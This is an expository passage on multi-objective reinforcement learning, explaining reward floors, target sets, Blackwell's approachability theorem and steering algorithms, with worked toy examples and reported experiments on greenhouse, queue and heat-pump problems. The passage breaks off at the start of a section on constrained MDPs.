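# Reward floors as target sets in multi-objective reinforcement learning

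## Return vectors, reward floors and the region they define

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. In the standard version, the agent receives a single number as its reward at each step, which suits many tasks badly. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick, avoid bumping into people and not drain its battery, and improving one of these usually worsens another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective at each step.

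The designer must still decide what the agent should do when the objectives conflict. The most common method is scalarisation, which turns the reward vector into one number, usually a weighted sum, for the agent to maximise. Another is to set a reward floor for each objective, the lowest result the designer will accept, and require the agent to meet every floor. The results that meet all the floors form a region called the target set, and the agent learns to get its results into that region. The mathematics goes back to a theorem on repeated games that David Blackwell published in 1956. Researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning, and have recently used reward floors in training language models.

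### Several rewards, one return for each

Most of the theory models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states (such as a robot's position and battery level) and actions. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised one assigns probabilities to the actions.

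In a vector-valued MDP, each step yields K numbers instead of one. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) calls them measurements, a neutral term that fits because not all of them are quantities to maximise. In the paper's small grid world, for example, they include the distance travelled, whether the agent has hit a rock and which cells it has visited.

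A policy produces a long stream of such vectors, so judging it takes a summary. For objective i, the discounted return is

zᵢ = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ],

where E stands for the expected value over all the chance events and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 100 counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The long-run average return is

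zᵢ = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[ rᵢ(0) + rᵢ(1) + … + rᵢ(T − 1) ],

which ignores any finite opening stretch, however bad. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, set the two side by side and hold that the average is the better measure in many applications. Where every episode (one run of the task from start to finish) has a fixed number of steps, a plain expected total will do. Whichever summary one picks, the outcome is a list of K numbers, the policy's return vector z = (z₁, …, z_K).

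In a toy example with one state, each episode consists of a single choice among three actions. Action A gives the reward vector (10, 0), meaning 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second. Action B gives (0, 10), and action C gives (4, 4). Because each episode lasts one step, there is nothing to discount, and the return vectors of the three deterministic policies are these three reward vectors.

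### What the agent can achieve

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode and plays A on heads and B on tails. Its expected return is (5, 5), which none of the three actions gives on its own. This is a mixed policy, meaning that the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If the agent draws a policy with return vector z with probability α, and otherwise one with return vector z′, the mixed policy's return vector is αz + (1 − α)z′. Varying α from 0 to 1 gives every point on the line segment between z′ and z.

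So whenever two return vectors are achievable, every point on the line segment between them is achievable too. This makes the achievable set convex, with no dents or holes. The set contains every return vector that some policy, including a mixed policy, can produce. In the toy case, it is the triangle with corners A, B and C.

An agent could also randomise inside the episode, tossing a coin afresh in each state. One might expect this to reach return vectors that a single draw at the start cannot. In finite MDPs it does not, and the reason is worth a short detour. For long-run averages, Luo and Pappas look at the occupancy measure, the share of time φ(x, u) that a policy spends in state x taking action u. These shares cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the flow into each state must equal the flow out of it. All of these conditions are linear, so the possible φ fill a polytope (a region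 with flat faces, such as a triangle or a cube), and its corners belong to deterministic policies. Each return is a weighted total of the shares,

zₖ = Σ φ(x, u) · rₖ(x, u), summed over all states x and actions u,

and a linear map of this kind sends a polytope to a polytope. The achievable set is then exactly the convex hull of the deterministic policies' return vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

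The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that no policy can leave the process stuck in one of several separate groups of states. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) obtains the same shape for discounted returns, provided the process has some chance of starting in any state. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives a third version, for expected totals in environments where the agent never returns to a state it has left. None of these results applies directly when the policies are neural networks of a fixed size, because the networks may not be able to represent every policy. Miryoosefi and colleagues instead define the policies to include every mixture of a finite collection of candidates, of any size, with one candidate drawn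 at the start. Convexity then follows whatever the candidates are.

One return vector dominates another if it is at least as large in every objective and strictly larger in at least one. The Pareto front consists of the achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates, so moving along it to gain in one objective always means losing in another. If the agent can use only the three deterministic policies of the toy case, C is on the front, because A is worse on the second objective and B is worse on the first. Once the agent may mix policies, the coin toss between A and B gives (5, 5), which dominates C's (4, 4), so C is no longer on the front. The front is then the straight edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

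Luo and Pappas conclude that a mixture of K deterministic policies is enough to reach any point on the front. The front lies on the boundary of the achievable set, whose faces have dimension at most K − 1, and by Carathéodory's theorem any point of a d-dimensional face is a mixture of at most d + 1 of its corners. The same number is enough for floors, because if some return vector meets all the floors, some point on the front is at least as good in every reward and so meets them too. An agent with two floors can therefore meet them by mixing two deterministic policies, if they can be met at all.

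The return vectors here are expected values. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B has the return vector (5, 5), but no single episode has a return of (5, 5). Whether that is good enough depends on whether the floor must hold on average or in every episode.

### Floors, shortfalls and distance

Write τᵢ for the floor on objective i. The target set is

W = { z : zᵢ ≥ τᵢ for all i }.

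The region W is an orthant shifted so that its corner is at (τ₁, …, τ_K). In two dimensions, it is the quarter-plane above and to the right of the corner. The floors are feasible if a single policy can meet them all, that is, if W intersects the achievable set.

For a return vector outside W it helps to know how far outside it is and which way to go, and an orthant makes both easy. The squared distance from z to a point y in W is the sum of the terms (yᵢ − zᵢ)². Since W places no joint condition on the coordinates, one can make each term as small as possible separately. Where zᵢ already clears its floor, set yᵢ = zᵢ, at no cost. Where it does not, the smallest value allowed is yᵢ = τᵢ. The closest point of W, called the projection of z, is therefore z with each deficient coordinate raised to its floor:

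Π(z)ᵢ = max(zᵢ, τᵢ).

The amount of the raise is the shortfall, sᵢ = max(0, τᵢ − zᵢ). The distance is the root of the summed squared shortfalls,

d(z, W) = √(s₁² + … + s_K²),

and the direction that leads from z to W by the shortest route is the shortfall vector divided by its own length, u = s / d(z, W). No entry of u is negative, and an objective that already clears its floor gets an entry of zero. The steering rule that descends from Blackwell's theorem uses these entries as weights, so the agent works hardest on whatever is furthest behind.

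For the toy case, with two choices of floors:

| Policy | Return vector | Shortfalls, floors (4, 4) | Distance | Shortfalls, floors (6, 6) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 6) | 6 |
| B | (0, 10) | (4, 0) | 4 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| C | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| A or B by a fair coin | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

C meets floors of (4, 4) exactly, and any mixture of A and B that plays A between 40 and 60 per cent of the time also meets them. An agent that could not mix would have to play C to meet them, even though C does not maximise any weighted sum of the two rewards.

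Floors of (6, 6) are not feasible because they add up to 12, and the two returns never add up to more than 10. The nearest achievable point is (5, 5), at distance √2. The two shortfalls must total at least 2, and the sum of their squares is smallest for a given total when they are equal, so the minimum is a shortfall of 1 on each. More generally, nonnegative floors are feasible here exactly when τ₁ + τ₂ ≤ 10.

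*Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) measures an agent's performance by the distance from its average return vector to the target set. An agent that cannot reach the set therefore still has a sensible goal, which is to make that distance small. The paper describes an unreachable set by the margin δ by which it would have to expand on all sides before the agent could reach it. For floors of (6, 6) in the toy case, the smallest such δ is √2.

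Changing the units can move the nearest achievable point, but it doesn't affect whether the floors are feasible. Suppose someone records the second objective in units a tenth of the size, so that B yields (0, 100) and the floors become (6, 60). The available policies are the same and the floors are still infeasible. But each original unit of shortfall on the second objective now counts as ten, and the nearest achievable point moves to about (4.02, 5.98) in the old units. Nearly all the shortfall is now on the first objective, only because the units changed. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of weighted sums, in which an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the total even with a small weight. With floors, the choice of scale doesn't matter as long as the agent can meet them. Once they are infeasible, a designer who cares where the agent ends up has to choose the scales deliberately.

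### Costs, bands and service guarantees

Many requirements are ceilings, such as limits on energy use or crash frequency. We can turn a ceiling on a quantity c into a floor by negating it. Since c ≤ c̄ is equivalent to −c ≥ −c̄, we treat −c as a reward with floor −c̄. In one experiment, Miryoosefi and colleagues required a discounted reward of at least −0.17 and a discounted probability of hitting a rock of at most 0.2. If we negate the probability, the target set is the orthant with its corner at (−0.17, −0.2).

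Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, begin their algorithms with the same trick, but they warn that for undiscounted totals over an unlimited number of steps, their calculations are sound only if all the rewards have the same sign. In that setting, floors on gains can't be freely combined with negated costs. This restriction doesn't apply with discounting or a fixed number of steps.

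Such regions arise naturally in telecommunications. Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, consider networks that sell service guarantees and carry data in small packets called cells. The operator promises a user a minimum cell rate (MCR), which is a lower bound on the available bandwidth, and a maximum cell loss ratio (CLR), which is an upper bound on the fraction of cells lost. The target set is [MCR, ∞) × [0, CLR]. The lower bound of zero is redundant because a fraction cannot be negative, so negating the loss ratio again gives an orthant, with floors MCR and −CLR. The operator has to meet both guarantees while traffic and outside disturbances vary, but does not have to maximise anything.

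Mannor and Shimkin also describe a guarantee that an orthant cannot express directly. The operator might promise one loss ratio up to a certain cell rate and allow a higher ratio above that rate. The acceptable loss then depends on the rate, so the region is no longer a rectangle. Their other example is a greenhouse where the permissible humidity depends on the temperature.

Some of these cases can still be written as floors by adding coordinates. Returns add up linearly, so a floor on any fixed linear combination of rewards is a floor on one more reward. A band, such as a temperature between two limits, becomes two floors, one on the temperature and one on its negative. Dima and colleagues give the instruction to buy a total of ten oranges and apples at no more than one euro apiece. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c, this becomes five floors: o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a ≥ 10, −(o +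 a) ≥ −10 and o + a − c ≥ 0. Any target set with finitely many flat sides can be written this way, although distances in the enlarged space differ from those in the original one. Finitely many floors can only approximate a curved set, such as a ball. Miryoosefi and colleagues used a ball when they also required the agent's visits to the cells of a grid to lie within a certain Euclidean distance of an even spread.

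### Good enough, and no ranking beyond that

A target set divides return vectors into acceptable and unacceptable, without ranking the vectors within either group. Under floors of (4, 4), the points (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 4) are equally good, even though (5, 5) dominates (4, 4). Mannor and Shimkin state explicitly that the concept in its basic form is constraint satisfaction, not optimisation. They briefly connect it to Herbert Simon's account of how people decide, in which people seldom look for the best option and instead accept one that meets aspiration levels they set beforehand. A floor is such an aspiration level. The link lends the formulation some psychological plausibility, but it does not show that a machine should choose the same way.

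Dima and colleagues give their agent an "aspiration set" of acceptable expected totals for its rewards, and the agent has to bring its own expected totals into that set. Their motive is safety. An agent that maximises a badly specified reward may collect a great deal of it in unintended ways, often through extreme actions, whereas an agent that only has to reach a region can use its remaining freedom to act cautiously. Their aspiration sets are bounded, but reward floors define an orthant, which is unbounded. Floors remove the agent's reason to push a reward ever higher but don't forbid it from doing so, and a policy with an extremely large return on one objective is still acceptable if it clears the other floors. Floors intended to moderate an agent's behaviour therefore need to be combined with some ceilings.

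### Three questions about the same picture

Forejt and colleagues, who work on the automatic verification of probabilistic systems, name three kinds of query about the achievable set and the floors. An achievability query fixes a threshold for every objective and determines whether some policy meets them all. A numerical query leaves one threshold open and finds the best value it can take while the others are still met. A Pareto query leaves every threshold open and finds the whole Pareto front.

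Their example is an MDP with two deterministic policies, one of which reaches two states of interest with probabilities (0.4, 0.6) and the other with (0.1, 0.9). Thresholds of (0.2, 0.7) are achievable, but (0.4, 0.7) are not. If the second probability must be at least 0.7, the first can be at most 0.3, and reaching that value requires a mixture that selects the first policy with probability 2/3. The Pareto front is the line segment between the two policies' points.

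In the toy case, the answer to the first question is yes for floors of (4, 4) and no for (6, 6). For the second question, suppose the agent must maximise the first return while keeping the second return at 4 or more. The best point is (6, 4), which the agent reaches by playing A 60 per cent of the time and B the rest. Without mixing, its best option is C, which gives a first return of 4, so randomising raises the first return by 2. The answer to the third question is the edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

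Existing software supports all three kinds of query. Forejt and colleagues built their method into PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models. The *Multi-objective Properties* page of its manual gives a numerical query that finds the least expected time among strategies whose expected energy use is at most 1.45. The manual also notes that an ordinary PRISM property has to hold for all strategies, while a multi-objective query by default checks only whether one suitable strategy exists. Storm, another model checker, accepts the same three kinds of query. If the fixed thresholds in a numerical query are not achievable together, it returns "False" instead of a number.

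The three questions take quite different amounts of work. Someone who has the whole front can derive the other two answers from it, but Forejt and colleagues warn that the number of faces on the front can be exponential in the size of the problem, though their algorithms needed few steps on most practical examples. Answering an achievability query can take much less work. For example, maximising the average of the two returns once is enough to rule out floors of (6, 6), because that average never exceeds 5 and meeting the floors would require at least 6. Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest answering the second question by repeating the first in a binary search, raising the floor on the favoured objective after each yes and lowering it after each no.

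Work on target sets, starting with Blackwell, addresses the first question. The theory of constrained Markov decision processes addresses the second, and Pareto-front methods address the third.

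## Blackwell's theorem and steering an average return into a target set

A designer who has set reward floors needs to know whether the agent can meet them, and how. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, answered both questions for a harder case, a repeated game against an opponent. In each round, the agent and the opponent each pick an action, and the two choices determine a vector of payoffs. A target set W is approachable if the agent has a strategy that guarantees its average payoff vector will end up in W whatever the opponent does.

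Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies when the payoff is a single number. If the agent has a reply worth at least c on average to each randomised choice the opponent could make, then it also has one randomised choice worth at least c on average against all of them. Knowing the opponent's plan therefore doesn't increase the average payoff the agent can guarantee. This result does not extend to vector payoffs, as *Mathematics of Machine Learning* (Rigollet and Forrow, 2015) shows with a small example. The agent picks a number a and the opponent picks a number b, both between 0 and 1. The payoff vector is (a, b), and the target set is the diagonal where a = b. The agent could match any b it knew in advance, but no single a works against every b. It can still bring its average payoff onto the diagonal by copying the opponent's previous number in each round. After t rounds, the averages of a and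 b differ by at most 1/t.

### Two conditions for convex target sets

Let r(p, q) be the expected payoff vector when the agent draws its action with probabilities p and the opponent with probabilities q. Shimkin (2016), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, states Blackwell's theorem for closed convex sets in two equivalent forms. W is approachable exactly when the response condition holds:

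for every q there is a p such that r(p, q) lies in W.

It is also approachable exactly when the half-space condition holds:

for every unit vector u there is a p such that u · r(p, q) ≥ inf { u · y : y in W } for every q.

Under the response condition, the agent sees the opponent's probabilities before choosing its own. Under the half-space condition, the agent must choose first, but it only needs to keep its expected payoff on the correct side of a single hyperplane that touches W and is perpendicular to u.

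The half-space beyond that boundary contains all of W, so an agent that can answer every q with a payoff in W can also answer every q with a payoff in the half-space. Whether a payoff lies in the half-space depends only on the number u · r(p, q). The minimax theorem therefore applies, and some single p keeps the payoff in the half-space against every q.

If the response condition fails, there is some q for which no p puts r(p, q) in W. The opponent can play that q forever, and the agent's average payoff then converges to the set of vectors r(p, q) over all p. This set is closed, bounded and convex and does not meet W, so the average eventually stays at least a fixed distance from W. We still need to show that the half-space condition is enough to approach W.

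### Why the distance shrinks as 1/√t

Blackwell's strategy depends only on the average payoff so far. Let z̄ₜ be the average payoff after t rounds, yₜ the closest point to it in W, and dₜ the distance between them. If z̄ₜ lies outside W, the agent finds the direction u from z̄ₜ to yₜ and plays the p that the half-space condition provides for u. Otherwise, the agent may play anything.

The next payoff rₜ₊₁ enters the average with weight 1/(t + 1), so

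z̄ₜ₊₁ − yₜ = t/(t + 1) · (z̄ₜ − yₜ) + 1/(t + 1) · (rₜ₊₁ − yₜ).

Since yₜ belongs to W, the new distance dₜ₊₁ is at most the length of this vector. Squaring the length and multiplying by (t + 1)² gives

(t + 1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² dₜ² + ‖rₜ₊₁ − yₜ‖² + 2t (z̄ₜ − yₜ) · (rₜ₊₁ − yₜ).

The vector z̄ₜ − yₜ in the last term points straight away from W, while the agent's choice of p keeps the expected payoff on W's side of the boundary through yₜ. The last term is therefore zero or negative on average. Let D be the largest possible distance between a payoff vector and one of the points yₜ. Each round then adds at most D² to the expected value of t² dₜ², so after t rounds that value is at most tD². Dividing by t² gives an expected squared distance of at most D²/t, and the expected distance is at most

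D/√t.

An orthant is unbounded, but D is finite if the payoffs are bounded, because projecting onto an orthant only raises coordinates that are below their floors up to those floors.

Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, allows the payoffs to be random, with bounded second moments, and shows that the average still converges to W with probability one. He also points out that the agent doesn't need to observe the opponent's actions, since the strategy uses only the payoff vectors. Shimkin obtains a faster rate, (log t)/t, for bounded sets with a smoothly curved boundary, once the agent's randomisation is averaged out. That result does not cover an orthant, which has corners and flat sides. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) derives the steering directions from no-regret algorithms instead of projections. The average performance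 of a no-regret algorithm catches up with that of the best fixed choice.

### Testing floors with non-negative weights

Many reinforcement learning tasks have no opponent. In these tasks, a round is an episode, p is a mixed policy, and the expected payoff is a return vector z from the achievable set. The response condition then holds exactly when some achievable return vector lies in W, meaning the floors are feasible.

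The half-space condition becomes a test on weights. If any entry of u is negative, u · y has no lower limit on the orthant, because that coordinate of y can grow without end, and the condition holds automatically. If every entry is zero or more, the smallest value of u · y is at the corner, where it equals u · τ. The length of u makes no difference. So the floors are feasible exactly when

max { w · z : z achievable } ≥ w · τ for every weight vector w with no negative entries.

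There is also a direct proof, which shows how to find weights that fail the test. If an achievable z meets every floor, then w · z ≥ w · τ for any non-negative w, so feasible floors always pass. Now suppose the floors are infeasible. Let z* be the achievable point closest to W and s its vector of shortfalls. Since the achievable set is convex, moving from z* towards any other achievable z cannot bring the agent closer to W, so s · z ≤ s · z*. Each sᵢ is either zero or τᵢ − z*ᵢ, so s · τ = s · z* + ‖s‖². With w = s, the largest achievable weighted return is therefore less than s · τ by ‖s‖², which proves the floors infeasible. If we scale s to unit length, the gap in the test equals the distance from the achievable set to W.

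Each choice of w gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which is to maximise one weighted sum of the rewards. If the maximum for any w is too low to be consistent with the floors, no policy can meet them all. Passing this test for one w doesn't show that the floors can be met, because the test may still fail for another.

In the toy case, let the weights be w and 1 − w. Action A earns a weighted return of 10w, B earns 10(1 − w) and C earns 4. The best of the three is always at least 5, so C is never the best. Floors of (4, 4) require a weighted return of 4 for every w, so they pass every test by at least 1. Floors of (6, 6) require 6, so they fail when w is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortfall is largest at equal weights, where the best weighted return is 5. If those weights are scaled to unit length, (0.71, 0.71), the shortfall becomes √2, or about 1.41, which is the distance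 from (5, 5) to the target set.

### Steering in the toy case

Steering does not go through all the weights. It uses only those that the current shortfalls pick out. For floors of (4, 4), suppose the agent starts with A and also plays A whenever its average is already inside the target set:

| Episode | Action | Average return so far | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (10, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 2 | B | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
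| 3 | A | (6.67, 3.33) | (0, 0.67) |
| 4 | B | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| 5 | A | (6, 4) | (0, 0) |
| 6 | A | (6.67, 3.33) | (0, 0.67) |
| 7 | B | (5.71, 4.29) | (0, 0) |
| 8 | A | (6.25, 3.75) | (0, 0.25) |

After the first episode, only the second objective is below its floor, so the steering direction is (0, 1) and B is the best action for it. Playing B brings the average to (5, 5), inside the target set. The next A moves the average out of the set, and the next B brings it back. These departures get smaller because each episode counts for less in a longer average. A single A in episode t can leave the second average at most 4/t below its floor, which is 0.04 by episode 100. The general bound, D/√t, is much looser. D is about 11.7 here, so the bound is 1.17 after 100 episodes.

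The rule lets the agent choose any action inside the target set, so runs that satisfy the floors can end with different averages. If the agent plays A there, its average approaches (6, 4). If it plays C from the third episode on, its average moves from (5, 5) towards (4, 4) without leaving the set.

The agent can use the same rule when the floors are infeasible, so it doesn't need to know beforehand whether it can meet them. With floors of (6, 6), its average again moves from (10, 0) to (5, 5), where the shortfalls are equal and A and B tie. Playing either one moves the average away, the next episode brings it back, and the average settles at (5, 5), the closest achievable point. A step in a proof by Mannor and Shimkin explains why this works more generally. If W is enlarged on all sides by a margin δ, the shortest route to the enlarged set from any point outside it runs along the same line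 as the shortest route to W. An agent that steers towards W is therefore also steering towards the enlarged set, and if that set is approachable, the agent's average ends up within δ of W.

### Markov games and the need for a recurrent state

In a repeated game, the players face the same game every round. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, their actions affect the next state as well as the payoff, so an action that moves the average payoff towards W now may lead to a state with poor payoffs later. Shimkin and Shwartz extended Blackwell's theorem to such games in 1993. Their approach, as Mannor and Shimkin restate it, is to pick a reference state and treat the time between consecutive visits to it as one round.

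At each visit, the agent checks its average reward vector. If the average lies outside W, the agent calculates the direction u to the closest point of W and follows one policy until the next visit. That policy must guarantee that the average reward per cycle lies on W's side of the boundary. This average is the expected total reward over the cycle divided by the cycle's expected length. The agent can use a policy that does best against the worst opponent in the scalar game with reward u · r, and this policy can be stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. For convex target sets, the condition is again both necessary and sufficient, and if W is not approachable, the opponent has a stationary policy that keeps the average away from it.

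The construction assumes that the game keeps returning to the reference state. The expected square of the return time must stay below a fixed number whatever policies the two players use. For a delivery robot, the reference state might be its charging dock. Every policy, including poor ones, would then have to bring the robot back to the dock, whatever the opponent did. If the states and actions are finite, it is enough that the reference state can be reached from every other state under every pair of stationary deterministic policies. Mannor and Shimkin mention a weaker version, in which each player only needs some policy that guarantees a return to the reference state. Without any condition of this kind, the average reward an agent can guarantee may depend on where it starts, and they consider exact results extremely hard to obtain.

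The overall policy is not stationary, even if each cycle uses a stationary policy, because the agent can act differently on two visits to the same state if its average has changed in between. Mannor and Shimkin illustrate this with temperature control. The agent can run a cooler or a heater, each of which overshoots the desired band by an amount that depends on the weather. Say the band is 20 to 22 °C, the cooler takes the room to between 10 and 15 °C, and the heater takes it to between 27 and 32 °C. If the agent chooses between them with fixed probabilities, the average can vary by five degrees with the weather, so the agent cannot guarantee that it falls in the two-degree band. But if the agent cools whenever the average so far exceeds 22 °C and heats whenever it is below 20 °C, the long-run average ends up in the band, even though the temperature itself is always outside it.

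This advantage comes from the opponent. Mannor and Shimkin note that in an MDP without one, a single stationary policy can approach any approachable set, though that policy may need to randomise. Steering is one way to find an acceptable result in such an MDP, and other methods may work as well. Steering is attractive in practice because it needs only algorithms for ordinary single-reward problems.

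### Many directions at once, or one at a time

The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows the game. Learning the game is difficult because the steering direction can change at every visit to the reference state, and each new direction poses a new learning problem. Mannor and Shimkin's 2004 paper gives two algorithms for this problem.

Multiple Directions Reinforcement Learning covers the unit sphere with a finite grid of directions and assigns a separate learner to each direction. At every visit to the reference state, the agent uses the learner for the grid direction closest to the one it needs. That learner's reward is the reward vector projected onto its direction. The other learners pause, unless they use a method such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. Only the directions that keep coming up matter, and their learners become well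 trained. The average reward ends up within a chosen tolerance ε of the target set.

The drawback is the number of learners, whose bound grows as (1/ε)ᴷ for K objectives and tolerance ε. With three objectives, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by eight. Mannor and Shimkin expect far fewer learners to be enough in practice. Floors also reduce the number needed, because their steering directions never have negative entries and most of the sphere can be left out.

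Current Direction Reinforcement Learning keeps one learner. It calculates the direction from the current average to the target set, then keeps that direction fixed for a block of steps long enough for the learner to come within ε of the best guaranteed reward. At the end of the block, it calculates a new direction and starts a new learner. Using one learner at a time saves memory, but the basic version discards what the agent learned in the previous block. If the learning time grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, and ε shrinks from block to block while the blocks lengthen to match, the average converges to the target set itself instead of a slightly enlarged one.

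Mannor and Shimkin describe a variant for an agent that has a few ready-made policies. It uses a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing among options of unknown value, to find the best of these policies for the current direction.

They tested the many-directions method on two simulated problems. In the greenhouse problem, the agent chooses one of three curves relating temperature to humidity, and an adversarial weather process picks the point on the curve. No stationary policy can guarantee an acceptable average, but with nine directions and a form of Q-learning for games, the method brought the average into the target set in all three sample runs of 100,000 steps, though three runs are more an illustration than a test. The average then stayed mostly along the set's edge, as the weather kept pushing it out and the agent kept pushing it back.

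The other problem is a queue with room for nine messages. A message arrives with probability 0.5 per step, and the agent sets the probability of serving one to 0.5 or 0.8. It earns 0.5 for each vacant place and has to keep its average service rate below a limit. The reward has no fixed floor, so the algorithm searches a nested family of target sets for the highest floor it can meet. With ten directions, the estimated best reward was 4.02 for a limit of 0.75, 3.92 for 0.65 and 3.45 for 0.55. These rewards correspond to average queues of about 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1 messages.

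The ordering is right, but the values appear to be too low. Mannor and Shimkin report no exact solution, though the model is small enough to check by hand. A rule that serves slowly when the queue is empty and fast otherwise has an average service rate of about 0.64, within the limit of 0.65, and earns about 4.2, which is higher than the learned estimate of 3.92. Constant exploration and incomplete learning probably account for some of the difference.

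### Steering towards a point on the Pareto front

Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, adapted geometric steering to a different purpose: their agent steers towards a target point to try to produce Pareto-optimal behaviour. In their comparison, two algorithms, w-steering and Q-steering, did substantially better than stationary deterministic policies. The toy case gives one reason to expect this. Alternating between A and B yields an average of (5, 5), while the best balanced result from a single deterministic policy is C's (4, 4). A stationary policy that randomises could also reach (5, 5), so beating deterministic policies does not show that an agent without an opponent has to steer.

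Q-steering and w-steering differ in how they handle the recurrent state. When the agent had no information about which states recur, Q-steering significantly outperformed w-steering. Vamplew and colleagues also let a person view the Pareto front and move the target point while the agent was learning. They applied Q-steering with function approximation to control a battery in a home with solar panels.

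### Continuous states and a single learner

A recurrent state is a natural way to mark cycles when there are finitely many states. In a heated room, where temperature and humidity vary continuously, the system will practically never return to exactly the same state, and the expected wait for a return is infinite. In *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes under Adversarial Disturbances*, Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu replace the state with a region, called the return set. A cycle ends the first time the system is in this region after a minimum number of steps. Without the minimum, cycles would last only one step while the system stayed in the region.

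They still need a guarantee that the system comes back to the return set. They assume a function V of the state, never below 1, whose expected value shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step outside that set, under any policy and any disturbance. V then measures how far the system has strayed. Since V cannot keep shrinking, the system must return, and the probability of a long absence falls geometrically with its length. This bounds the mean and the mean square of the cycle length even while the policy is changing, so the assumption serves the same purpose as Shimkin and Shwartz's and is comparably strict.

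A single actor-critic replaces the parallel learners. The critic estimates the value of states under the current weighted reward, and the actor adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The policy changes only at the end of each cycle. The weights follow the direction to the target set, but their steps shrink relative to the actor's, so the actor's objective is almost constant. Unlike Mannor and Shimkin's frozen-direction method, this method keeps what it has learned when the direction changes.

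In the long run, the distance from the average to the target set is at most

Δ + ε + 2R · ‖λ − λ*‖ + H/L.

Each term is a separate source of error:

- Δ is the amount by which the actor's guaranteed weighted reward falls short of the best its class of policies could guarantee.
- ε is the amount by which that class fails the half-space condition even at its best.
- λ is the direction in use, λ* is the exact direction to the target set, and R is the largest possible length of a reward vector, so the term measures the cost of an outdated direction.
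- H is the greatest difference in value between two starting points in the return set, and L is the minimum cycle length. This error arises once per cycle, so longer cycles dilute it.

The bound holds against every disturbance strategy, but it is useful only if Δ is small, and Misra and colleagues do not prove that the actor will learn well enough to make Δ small.

They tested the method in simulation on a room of 50 m² with a heat pump. Every 15 minutes the agent chose one of ten combinations of heating, ventilation, humidification and dehumidification, while an adversary shifted the outdoor temperature and decided when people were in the room. The requirements were ceilings, which they turned into floors by negation: an average departure from the band of 20.5 to 24 °C of at most 0.5 K, an average energy cost of at most €0.20 per hour, and an average departure from the band of 30 to 60 per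 cent humidity of at most 0.03, or three percentage points. They multiplied the three quantities by 1, 4 and 20 before measuring distances. The results after 180 simulated days, averaged over 12 runs with different random seeds, were as follows:

| Method | Distance to target set (± standard error) | Comfort violation, K | Humidity violation | Cost, € per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 0 | ≤ 0.5 | ≤ 0.03 | ≤ 0.20 |
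| Steering, one actor-critic | 0.064 ± 0.016 | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 ± 0.021 | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Steering, 15 parallel learners | 0.209 ± 0.019 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Constrained method | 0.316 ± 0.097 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 |
| Rule-based thermostat | 3.208 ± 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 |

The constrained method maximised comfort subject to the limits on cost and humidity. The thermostat kept the temperature almost perfectly in its band at the lowest cost, but let the humidity go far outside its limits. Because of the factor of 20, humidity accounts for most of the thermostat's distance from the target set.

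The single actor-critic came closest to the target set, but on average narrowly missed the comfort and cost requirements. Its lead over fixed equal weights is about two standard errors, which is suggestive at best with 12 runs. The comparison with 15 parallel learners depends heavily on the time available. One cycle lasted a day, so if the directions came up equally often, each learner had only 12 days of experience. The parallel method might narrow the gap over a longer run, but waiting years for that would be impractical for a building operator.

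The experiment also does little to test the new theory of return sets. Misra and colleagues chose a return set that contains every state the room can reach, so every cycle ended after exactly 96 steps, and the system never had to return to the set from outside it.

In a further test, they changed the floors on day 120, allowing a comfort violation of only 0.10 K and a humidity violation of 0.01 but raising the cost limit to €0.23 per hour, and restarted the running averages. The steering direction adjusted to the new target set without retuning. The distance to the set fell again and then levelled off above zero, which they attribute to the limits of the policy class. The method is, however, sensitive to the amount of randomness in the policy. With too little, most runs settled on nearly deterministic behaviour before they had explored enough and failed to reach the target set. Too much randomness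 also prevented the policy from reaching it, because its choices stayed too close to random.

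## Constrained Markov decision processes: one objective to maximise, floors on the rest

Steering brings an agent's average return into the target set and has no preference beyond that. Many designers do have a preference. The owner of a delivery robot might want as many deliveries as possible, so long as collisions and energy use stay within limits. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) singles out one reward to maximise and keeps floors on the others:

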